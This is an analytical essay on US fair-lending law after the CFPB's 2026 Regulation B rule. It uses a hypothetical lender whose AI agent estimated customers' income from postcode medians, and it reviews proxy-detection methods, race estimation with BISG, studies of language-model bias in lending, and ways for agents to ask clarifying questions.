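The two main fair-lending statutes are the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. The Fair Housing Act covers renting and buying homes, including the loans that pay for them. ECOA covers every kind of credit, so both statutes apply to a loan secured on the borrower's home, but only ECOA applies to a credit card. ECOA originally prohibited discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from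 public assistance. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules under ECOA, called Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A lender can do this openly, by giving women lower credit limits, or covertly, by picking a neutral-looking field in order to keep out a racial group. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others and that the lender cannot justify. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements kept out Black workers and had no demonstrated link to job performance.

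For almost fifty years Regulation B recognised both. Under its "effects test" for disparate impact, if a practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, the lender had to show that it met a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice could be unlawful if a less unequal one would have met the need about as well. For example, the official commentary said that a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate than others, but would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

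A minimum income for a customer's postcode is harder to defend than a minimum income for the customer, because the lender could meet the same need better by asking customers what they earn.

### What makes a field a proxy for race

Nearly every useful field in a credit file correlates with race, sex or age to some degree, so correlation alone can't make one an unlawful proxy. Regulators have traditionally treated a field as a proxy if its predictive power comes from its link to a protected characteristic.

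Suppose 4% of borrowers in group A and 8% in group B default, and subscribing to a particular magazine makes no difference within either group. If 80% of subscribers and 20% of non-subscribers belong to group B, then 7.2% of subscribers and 4.8% of non-subscribers default. Subscribing predicts default only because it predicts which group a borrower belongs to, so it is a proxy in the regulators' sense.

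*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination more broadly. Under its definition, a neutral field is a proxy if it is useful at least partly because it correlates with a protected characteristic, even if nobody intends this or knows about it. The paper expects AI to discriminate in this way whenever a protected characteristic helps predict the outcome and the model cannot get the same information more directly. For example, if ethnicity helps predict defaults in this way, a model trained to predict them will use magazine subscriptions that correlate with ethnicity, even if nobody mentions ethnicity.

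The postcode median fits neither account very well. In the invented table of 400 customers, exactly half of each group could afford the higher limit, so group membership did not help predict who could, and any predictive power the postcode had did not come from it. Yet the rule selected group A more than twice as often as group B because its errors differed between the groups, and a definition based on predictive power does not account for such errors. The agent also had no repayment data to learn from, and it chose *median_income* for its name rather than its predictive power.

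An effects test would still have applied to the query, because it doesn't require a complainant to prove that the field stands in for race.

### The rule of April 2026

In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include disparate-impact liability, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). On 13 November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

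Regulation B now provides that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. Under a rewritten comment on proxies, neutral criteria remain lawful unless they stand in for a protected characteristic and somebody has "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. The words "or applied" may matter for agents, since a lender could adopt a field innocently and later keep it in order to discriminate.

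Lenders and others asked the CFPB to go further. Some wanted it to declare that a statistical imbalance alone can never prove disparate treatment, but the agency left that question to the courts. Others asked whether lenders could keep using estimates of applicants' race to test their own lending, and the agency declined to give guidance.

The new rule is in force while two lawsuits challenge it. Two non-profit organisations and two fair-lending consultancies filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that the CFPB acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). In their complaint, they also object that the rule departs from fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). The court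 may never rule on these claims. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, points out that the plaintiffs must first show that the rule directly interfered with their core activities, and that a court dismissed a 2018 case by the same Alliance for lack of standing. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal news site, nevertheless expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

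A court could still decide that ECOA itself covers disparate impact, whatever Regulation B provides. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But ECOA protects lenders who comply in good faith with an official rule, even if a court later strikes it down, so a lender that relied on the 2026 text would have a defence for what it did before the ruling.

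By contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act does cover disparate impact, and the CFPB cannot change that by regulation. If the manager had asked about home-equity loans instead of card limits, the effects of the postcode query would still count, although a borrower might have to sue without a federal agency's help.

States can act too. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate of each applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. She relied on ECOA and the state's consumer-protection law. Like the postcode median, the college default rate assigns a group's figure to an individual. But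 people at Earnest had built the rate into the model, so the office did not have to work out who had chosen it.

### The case against the lender

Under ECOA as the CFPB now reads it, someone who wanted to hold the lender liable for the list of 412 customers would have to argue roughly like this:

1. The lender answers for what its agent does.
2. Drawing up the list was part of a credit transaction with people whom ECOA protects.
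3. The postcode median functioned as a proxy for race.
4. Somebody designed or applied it with the intention of disadvantaging people by race.
5. Therefore the lender discriminated.

The first premise is the safest. ECOA applies to creditors, and a query that a creditor's software runs on the creditor's data is the creditor's act. The court in the humanities grants case likewise quickly dismissed the argument that ChatGPT was to blame. A lender might blame the company that sold it the agent, but fair-lending law generally covers businesses that extend credit, not their suppliers. A stronger objection is that a lender's responsibility for an act does not establish its intent, an issue that returns in the fourth premise.

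The second premise is open to doubt. According to the official commentary, Regulation B generally protects people who have requested or received credit, which includes all of the lender's customers. But the statute defines an applicant as a person who applies, and a cardholder whom the lender did not invite has not applied for anything. Regulation B also prohibits discouraging people from applying, but under the 2026 rule, encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging those outside it. If the lender writes only to the 412 customers, the rest will find it hard to claim that they were discouraged.

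The third premise depends on facts the lender may not have. In a segregated area the median reflects both race and income, and under the regulators' traditional account someone would have to separate the two. The lender could fairly say that area income is obviously connected with what people earn. The customer could reply that the connection is weak, as the Canadian income studies found, and that the lender had salary deposits available.

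Most cases like this one would fail at the fourth premise. The manager asked about affordability and never saw a field name, the developer connected an agent to a database, and the marketing department bought the income table for some other purpose. The agent picked the field that looked most like income, and a court probably wouldn't treat a language model's processing as the lender's state of mind. If the agent had filtered on a column called *race*, there would be no need to look for a hidden motive, because using that column is itself unequal treatment. When the agent uses a proxy, the motive still has to be proved, and in this case there may not be one.

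The trace might show the agent reasoning about the ethnic make-up of districts, which a plaintiff would certainly put before the court as evidence of intent. A member of staff might also learn that the list was skewed and go on using it, but knowledge alone doesn't establish intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

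A more promising argument builds on the CFPB's own reasoning. ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was, and critics of the rule took this to mean that some violations are not intentional. The CFPB answered that intention comes in degrees, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of it. A customer could argue that a lender is reckless in this way if it lets an agent choose any field and never checks what it chose. The CFPB was writing about damages rather than liability, so the argument may not succeed, but it would at least shift attention from the agent to the people who deployed it.

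An effects test does not require the fourth premise. The customer would show the gap in selection rates, and the lender would reply that it needs to know who can afford more credit. The customer would then point to the salary deposits. The lender would probably lose on those facts, except for one complication.

In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court warned that a one-time decision may not be a policy. An agent that estimated income from postcode medians one day might use salary deposits the next, and the lender could argue that it had no fixed practice to challenge. The customer's best response is that the lender has a practice of letting the agent choose the proxy.

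### What a refusal notice must contain

Suppose customer C2210 asks for a limit of £6,000. She earns £60,000, but the median income in her postcode is £31,000. The agent enters the median as *annual_income* in the affordability tool, the tool returns a maximum of £3,900, and the lender refuses her request.

Regulation B requires a lender that refuses such a request to give the customer the specific, principal reasons, or to tell her that she may ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The regulation's sample form lists common reasons, including that the applicant's income is insufficient for the amount requested. A program that drafts the letter from the tool's inputs would very likely pick that reason, which would be false because the lender does not know what C2210 earns.

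This claim may be the strongest against the lender, since it does not depend on race, intention or effects. The 2026 rule also did not change the section on notices. C2210 would learn from an accurate letter that the lender had used the median income of her postcode, and she could then send in her payslips.

The lender could reply that "income insufficient" is a fair description of a decision based on estimated income, but that is hard to reconcile with the duty to describe the factors actually considered. It could also claim inadvertent error, which Regulation B excuses if the error was mechanical, electronic or clerical and the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it. A lender that never checks which fields its agent uses would struggle to show that it had such procedures. The duty to describe the factors also doesn't help the people missing from the manager's list, because they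 made no request and the lender therefore owes them no notice. Even with an accurate notice, C2210 would have to work out for herself whether her postcode had anything to do with race.

### How lenders look for proxies

Bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders have known little about how lenders check their own models. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, suppliers and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a designated unit for this work.

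The unit usually begins by sorting models by risk. As one supplier put it, the closer a model is to the consumer, the higher the risk. Reviewers then ask whether each input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected characteristic. Many institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of fields. They bar red fields from models and analyze yellow ones further.

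The riskiest models also get a full disparate-impact analysis. If it finds a problem, the lender looks for an alternative that performs about as well with less disparity. Most of those interviewed searched by removing one field at a time and retraining, which several of them thought useless for complex models. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

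The unit can only advise, and managers on the business side decide. Some refused to give up any model performance. One supplier had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another noticed that the same firms would let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

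Lenders kept these programmes going more from fear of examiners than from fear of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Testing mostly covered race and sex, because regulators seemed content with that. Black and colleagues caution that their sample is not representative and includes nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. They did the interviews before the CFPB changed the rule, so some of these programmes may have shrunk since.

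This process doesn't suit agents well, because reviewers check a fixed list of inputs before a model goes into use, and the lender's agent picked its field after the manager asked the question. *median_income* might well have been on a yellow list, but that list applied to credit models, and nobody had thought of a manager's question as one.

Many lenders separate the people who build models from the people who test them for bias, and only the testers may see data on race or sex. At one institution, modellers could use an automatic bias estimator only a limited number of times, because somebody who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic data from the results. An agent with access to every table can see that data while building a model unless someone restricts its access.

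### Model-risk guidance

Banks also have to guard against models that are wrong. From 2011 they followed federal guidance on this, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the change and says that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are novel and rapidly evolving.

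The postcode query probably falls outside the guidance for two reasons. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and it excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes that have no such theory behind them. The query only joins two tables and keeps the rows above £50,000, so it looks like one of these excluded processes. The guidance also explicitly excludes the kind of agent that wrote the query.

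Leaving agents out of the guidance does not exempt them from ECOA. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When they issued it, the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, including its appendix on compliance. The OCC has announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that for now bankers have to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves.

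### Whether effects should be enough

The legal argument over disparate impact depends on how the statutes are worded. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent, or to "otherwise make unavailable", a home because of race. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court read that phrase as referring to consequences. ECOA has no similar phrase. It prohibits discriminating "on the basis of" race and other protected characteristics, which the CFPB interprets as covering only intentional discrimination.

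The weak point in this reading is another section of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans. That section has no language about effects either, but the Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after passing the section.

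Supporters of the effects test can also cite a 1976 Senate report, which described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB answers that Congress enacted the statute, not the report. Appeals courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two have found that it does, with little analysis of the text, and two have assumed so without deciding.

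The main policy argument for the effects test is that intent is hard to prove, especially when a computer makes the decision. Many commenters on the rule made this point about AI-driven credit models. Rouzer, writing for an organisation that represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts suit, adds that the gap in home ownership between Black and White Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. That figure offers limited support for the test, because it reflects much besides lending and the gap persisted through decades in which the test was in force.

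Opponents say the test makes lenders think about race when they should ignore it. A lender that fears liability for unequal results may adjust its policies until the results look equal, and the CFPB doubts that this is constitutional. The agency also worries that lenders will avoid new methods, including AI models that might extend credit to more people. Industry commenters complained that examiners applied the test inconsistently. Supporters reply that the CFPB gave no example of a lender balancing its results by race, and that a loan to one customer doesn't take one away from another.

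The interviews by Black and colleagues partly support both sides. Lenders that hide racial data from their modellers and refuse to give up even a little accuracy do not seem to be balancing their results by race. But the complaint about uncertainty seems justified, since several interviewees wanted the regulator to give them a number, and one had hardly seen two institutions test in the same way.

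European lenders already work under a version of the effects test. The EU's Race Equality Directive and Britain's Equality Act 2010 both prohibit indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Claimants do not have to prove intent. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if ethnicity had motivated it, and could be indirect discrimination even if not. A lending rule based on postcodes could raise the same questions. The EU's new consumer-credit directive, which applies from November 2026, also requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about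 their own income and expenses, so using the postcode median could breach that requirement even without a finding of discrimination.

The difficulty of proving intent is an unusually strong argument for an effects test when an AI agent chooses the proxy. With a conventional credit model, somebody approved the list of fields, and a court can at least ask why. When an agent chooses a proxy for a lender's query, there may be nobody to ask, so a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination will rarely apply. An effects test would apply, but it would create a review burden that neither side of the debate has had to consider before. A lender's staff might ask an agent hundreds of questions a day, and no fair-lending unit could review each answer as thoroughly as it reviews a credit model.

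## Measuring discrimination through proxies

The usual measure of how differently a query affects groups is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the invented table, the lender's query selects 70 of the 200 customers in group B (35%) and 150 of the 200 in group A (75%), so group B's ratio is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

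In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Lenders calculate the same ratio, and 0.47 is far below 0.8.

The ratio doesn't account for chance. If an employer interviews eight people from each of two groups and hires six from one and four from the other, the ratio is 0.67, although a difference of two people could easily be luck. The ratio also doesn't account for whether the groups differ in what the lender cares about. They don't differ in the invented table, where the same number of customers in each group can afford the higher limit. Among those customers, the ratio is still only 0.56 (50% against 90%).

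### Whether a field carries a protected characteristic

The adverse impact ratio measures the result of a decision but doesn't show which field produced it. The postcode query has only one field that could be responsible, but a credit model may use hundreds, and someone has to check each of them for a link with race or sex.

A simple check is how much the field improves a guess about a person's group. Half of the customers in the invented table belong to group B. The share is 130 of 180 (72%) outside the high-income postcodes and 70 of 220 (32%) inside them. Someone who guessed each customer's group from the type of postcode would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% without it.

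The lender already keeps race out of its database, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, but the ratio is still 0.47. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* explains that this approach fails because other fields contain the same information. A name on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a combination of pages in a browsing history. Deleting the postcode as well would fix this query, but a larger model could recover some of the link from surnames or occupations. Without any data on race, the lender also cannot calculate the ratio.

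### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

The invented table has a column for each customer's group, but a real American lender usually doesn't. Regulation B generally bars lenders from recording an applicant's race, except for mortgages, where another law requires it. Lenders and regulators therefore estimate race, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to racial group *r* is

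*P*(*r* given *s* and *g*) = *P*(*r* given *s*) × *P*(*g* given *r*) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Both come from census data. Suppose 30% of people with customer C2210's surname are Black and 70% are White, and her area is home to 5 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The products are 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 1.5/2.2, or 68%.

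The formula assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is wrong wherever relatives with the same surname live near each other. A later version adds first names.

Regulators relied on these estimates in a series of cases against car lenders that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether guesses about borrowers' race could support such actions. Researchers also depend on them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender using 125,345 loan applications from 2021 to 2023, and the lender had estimated every applicant's race with BISG.

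Xin and colleagues checked the version with first names against 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. About 81% of the labels were right, and of the voters labelled White, 86% really were. But of the 433,825 Black voters, the method labelled 140,072 (32%) as White and only 65% as Black. The overall figure looks better mainly because most of the voters are White.

The errors also follow patterns. *STRATA* (2025), which reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG among Florida voters, cites evidence that the method often misclassifies minority residents of affluent areas as White. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes that BISG reportedly works less well for younger people. The census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation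 when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out.

Random mistakes in labelling customers' groups bring the adverse impact ratio closer to 1. If the lender labelled 80% of each group correctly and the mistakes were unrelated to postcode, it would find selection rates of 67% for group A and 43% for group B, and a ratio of 0.64 instead of 0.47. Mistakes that depend on the neighbourhood can have the opposite effect. Suppose the method assigns half of the 70 group B customers in high-income postcodes to group A and labels everyone else correctly. The apparent selection rates are then 79% and 21%, and the ratio falls to 0.27, because the query had selected every customer the method moved out of group B.

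Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode, and found that using estimated race distorted the premium gaps in both directions. Based on stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. With estimated race, the gap grew to $3.42. Misclassification alone would have reduced it to $1.71, but the errors were related to local prices. For Hispanic voters, the gap shrank slightly, from $3.55 to $3.32.

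*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that two common ways of estimating a disparity from these probabilities can give the wrong figure no matter how many applicants the data include. Some researchers therefore give a range of disparities compatible with the data instead of a single number.

The postcode query raises a more basic problem because BISG estimates race partly from the customer's address. A lender that used BISG to test whether postcodes reveal race would partly be comparing postcodes with themselves. Estimating race from surnames alone would avoid the overlap but would be less accurate, and a voluntary survey would take time and miss the customers who didn't reply.

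### A test for proxy capacity

Lenders that look for proxies often rely on correlations, which are averages over all customers. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes looking at a field's most revealing values instead. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research, has patents pending on some of the methods and has a commercial interest in them.

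Sharma's test measures a field's proxy capacity (how well someone could recreate the protected characteristic from it, as in Tschantz's account) in four steps:

1. Divide the field's values into regions, for example tenths of the customers in order of their postcode's median income.
2. Calculate the share of people in each region who belong to the protected group.
3. Take the highest of these shares.
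4. Treat the field as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold *T*.

The threshold depends on the group's overall share, *π*, and on a number *B* that the lender chooses:

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

*B* is a Bayes factor. Members of the group must be *B* times as likely as non-members to fall in the region. A fixed threshold of 95% would be simpler, but it would require very different evidence for different groups. If a group makes up half the population, its members would have to be 19 times as likely as others to fall in the region. If it makes up 3%, they would have to be about 614 times as likely, so fields that reveal membership of small minorities would usually pass.

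In the lender's invented table, 65% of group B and 25% of group A live outside the high-income postcodes, so the Bayes factor is 2.6. The largest share that one group makes up in either area is 72%. The threshold is 95% when *B* is 19 and 75% when *B* is 3, so the field passes at both, even though the query that uses it has an adverse impact ratio of 0.47. Dividing the postcodes more finely might reveal an area where nearly everyone belongs to one group, which would make the field fail. But a lender that relied only on this test could miss a large gap in outcomes, and Sharma accepts that lenders have reason to test for both.

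The test finds proxies that averages miss. In one of Sharma's synthetic datasets, members of the group were concentrated in a small range of the field's values. The correlation between field and group was only 0.02, but the highest share reached 0.91. In Adult, a widely used set of American census records, the test flagged "Husband" in the relationship field as a proxy for men and "Wife" as a proxy for women, so deleting the sex field would do little to hide people's sex.

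Lenders usually delete a field that fails such a review, which makes their models less accurate. Sharma instead trains a second model to calculate a correction for each person from the other fields, so that the adjusted field reveals less about the group. On synthetic data with strong, useful proxies, the adjusted fields kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost, and all of them passed the test.

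Sharma also tried this on 2018 Californian census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which covered 11.7% of people overall but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education reduced the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the correction lowered the highest share to 16% and avoided about three-quarters of the AUC loss caused by deletion.

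The result depends heavily on the lender's choice of *B*. Sharma used 19 for the synthetic data but 3 for the census data. With 19, the threshold for education would have been 72%, and the field would have passed without correction. Sharma suggests setting *B* by comparison with fields that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, but regulators have given no figure. The test also examines one field at a time, so it can pass fields that together reveal race. Sharma offers an adjustment for errors in estimated race, but it fails when the field was itself used to estimate race, as postcodes are in BISG.

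### The same mortgage application in two neighbourhoods

Conventional credit models use the same formula for every applicant, so a lender can examine the models' inputs one by one. A language model may weigh the same field differently from one application to the next, and researchers usually study such models by changing a detail and comparing the answers.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They showed the model each application twice. One version gave the real area's relative income and the percentage of its residents who were minorities. The other gave the figures for a mostly White area of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan were the same in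 both versions. The model had to approve or refuse the loan and, if it refused, choose from nine standard reasons.

The test covered four small open models, first with no instruction about bias and then with three different instructions about it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model refused the minority-area version, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

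| Instruction about bias | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Open Finance 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey ECOA | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was in Hispanic areas of New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to live in White areas. The corresponding approval rates give an adverse impact ratio of 0.69.

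For the same New York applications, Mistral refused 20.9% of each version, so its ratio was exactly 1. But where it refused both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-area version and 2.56 for the other version. It chose "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the minority-area refusals and 7.7% of the rest. A lender that checked only approval rates would miss these differences. Regulation B requires specific reasons, and an applicant told only "other" has nothing to correct or dispute.

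The application contained no credit history, but Llama Open Finance cited credit history in 52.6% of its refusals for Black areas in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched White areas. The model apparently supplied the missing information itself, as the lender's agent did.

Instructions against bias had mixed results. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap in refusals, but the model began to cite credit history more often for minority areas. When told to obey ECOA, Qwen refused minority-area applications even more disproportionately, and chose "other" more often for them in all 15 combinations.

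These models are much smaller than the ones a large lender would probably use. Agarwal and colleagues also presented the instructions in a format that three of the models had not seen in training, which could have weakened the instructions' effect. The missing credit scores may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application. The experimenters chose the neighbourhood fields and stated the minority percentage outright, so the results show how models use a proxy they are given, but not whether they would look for one themselves.

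### Names and a noisy benchmark

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) used names as proxies instead of neighbourhoods. It gave four models invented files on job candidates, loan applicants and patients. The files in each set were identical except for the name, which suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Although the title refers to agents, no model used a tool. Each decision was a single model call, and in one version the models could request more information but never received any.

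Random noise accounts for nearly all of the substantial bias reported in an early draft of the study. In that draft, the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the six names in a set was about 2.4 times the gap between two scores for the same file. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers. Morla and colleagues calculate that normally distributed noise alone would make the first gap 2.25 times the second.

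The corrected study has 7,909 decisions, grouped into 34 combinations of model, subject and prompt. Four combinations, all in hiring, showed a consistent difference between groups. In each, names that suggested White men scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. One of the four had an adverse impact ratio of 0.77, just under the four-fifths threshold. No lending combination showed a consistent difference, but each had only 12 applicants, enough at best to detect a large effect nine times in ten and a moderate one about half the time.

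Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It refused far more mortgages when it saw a high minority percentage, but names had no detectable effect on its lending decisions. Perhaps it responds more to an explicit percentage than to a hint from a name, but the mortgage study was also hundreds of times larger and could detect much smaller effects. The model could not choose what information to look at in either study.

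### Models that choose from a list

Two studies of generated code come closer to the lender's agent because they let the model choose the fields. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked language models to write programs for seven tasks, such as assessing creditworthiness. Each request listed the available fields, including sensitive ones like race, sex and age, and irrelevant ones like favourite colour. On average, a given sensitive field appeared in about 88% of programs when the program had to train a prediction model, and in about 59% when it had to use simple if-then rules.

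The models were selective about which fields they included. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive fields but only 11% of the irrelevant ones. As Bui and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained with race among its inputs does not necessarily make biased predictions, so these percentages measure the risk of bias rather than bias itself. They also did not test proxies such as postcodes. A model that dropped race but kept the postcode would have scored better on their measure than one that kept both.

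In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o to write functions that assess credit risk from nine fields, then ran the functions on the records of 1,000 German borrowers. They counted a function as biased on sex if changing only the borrower's sex altered the result for a substantial share of people (the cut-off was 10%). When GPT-4o had to use every field, 62% of its functions were biased on sex and 85% on age. When it could choose which fields to use, the share biased on sex fell to 21%, but the share biased on age rose to 94%.

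*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested two agents, AIDE and MLZero. Each agent received over 17,000 images of skin conditions, with a table that recorded skin tone, and had to build a program that detects cancer. Each made seven attempts with each of four instructions. When the instruction did not mention fairness, about half of MLZero's programs used skin tone as an input, while AIDE's never read the column. When the instruction added "Be fair towards skin tone", neither agent measured fairness between skin tones.

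AIDE's programs all measured fairness and included steps to improve it only when the instruction suggested specific methods. These steps usually gave under-represented skin tones more weight, but they didn't help. The programs were often little better than guessing for the darkest skin.

Even in this study, the researchers supplied the dataset, and the column recorded skin tone itself rather than a proxy. Chen and colleagues also tested models with web search, but as a source of outside knowledge, not of data about borrowers. Mahmud and Kandogan, like Lin and colleagues, showed that models readily find proxies but did not examine whom those proxies disadvantage. No published experiment appears to have had an agent search a database for a proxy and then measured how that proxy affects different racial groups. Nobody yet knows how often an agent would choose postcode medians, which carry information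 about race, over salary deposits if the lender's database held both.

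## Getting agents to ask about or disclose their assumptions

If the lender's manager knew that the list of 412 customers came from postcode medians, they could ask for better data or drop the idea. Developers can expose such an assumption before the agent writes a query by making it ask questions or by defining the company's terms. They can also check the query as it runs or attach the assumptions to the answer. All four methods have caught or could catch real mistakes, but a proxy is harder to catch than most other mistakes.

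### Asking first

Agents do much better when they can ask questions. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 incomplete requests for data. It got 22.8% right when it had to answer at once and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question a simulated user. Exploring the database may account for some of the gain. The tasks also favoured asking, because Li and colleagues had selected them from 300 requests, keeping only those the agent could solve when given every clarification it needed.

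Even so, the agent often left points unclarified or abandoned questions it had planned to ask. Li and colleagues therefore score the agent on its questions as well as its accuracy. A *grounded success* is a correct result where the agent asked about every point that needed clarifying. A *silent failure* is a wrong result where it didn't ask about at least one of them. This is narrower than a silent error, which also includes cases where the agent asks everything it should and still returns a plausible wrong number.

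Their remedy, PlanPool, moves the agent's list of questions out of the conversation, where the model can ignore it, and into a separate program:

1. The agent explores the database.
2. It writes a ranked list of questions for the user, and the program stores them in a pool.
3. The agent asks the question at the top of the pool and reads the reply. It can add a question that the reply raises, drop one that no longer matters, or go back to the data.
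4. The program accepts a final query only when the pool is empty.

In one test, a user wanted to know which museum artifacts needed urgent care. One of the agent's five planned questions was whether to use a field called *ConservePriorityScore* as the museum's Conservation Priority Index. The simulated user said no, because the index had to be calculated from four other fields. The agent then added a question about the formula and got the answer. An agent that hadn't asked about the field could easily have used it, because its name matches the request, just as *median_income* matches the lender's request.

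The table compares three versions of the agent on the 171 requests. The second was told to plan its questions, but nothing forced it to follow the plan.

| | Correct | Needed points raised | Grounded successes | Silent failures | Questions per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No plan** | 74.3% | 73.9% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| **Plan in the conversation** | 79.5% | 80.8% | 42.1% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
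| **PlanPool** | 81.3% | 87.5% | 49.1% | 8.2% | 4.2 |

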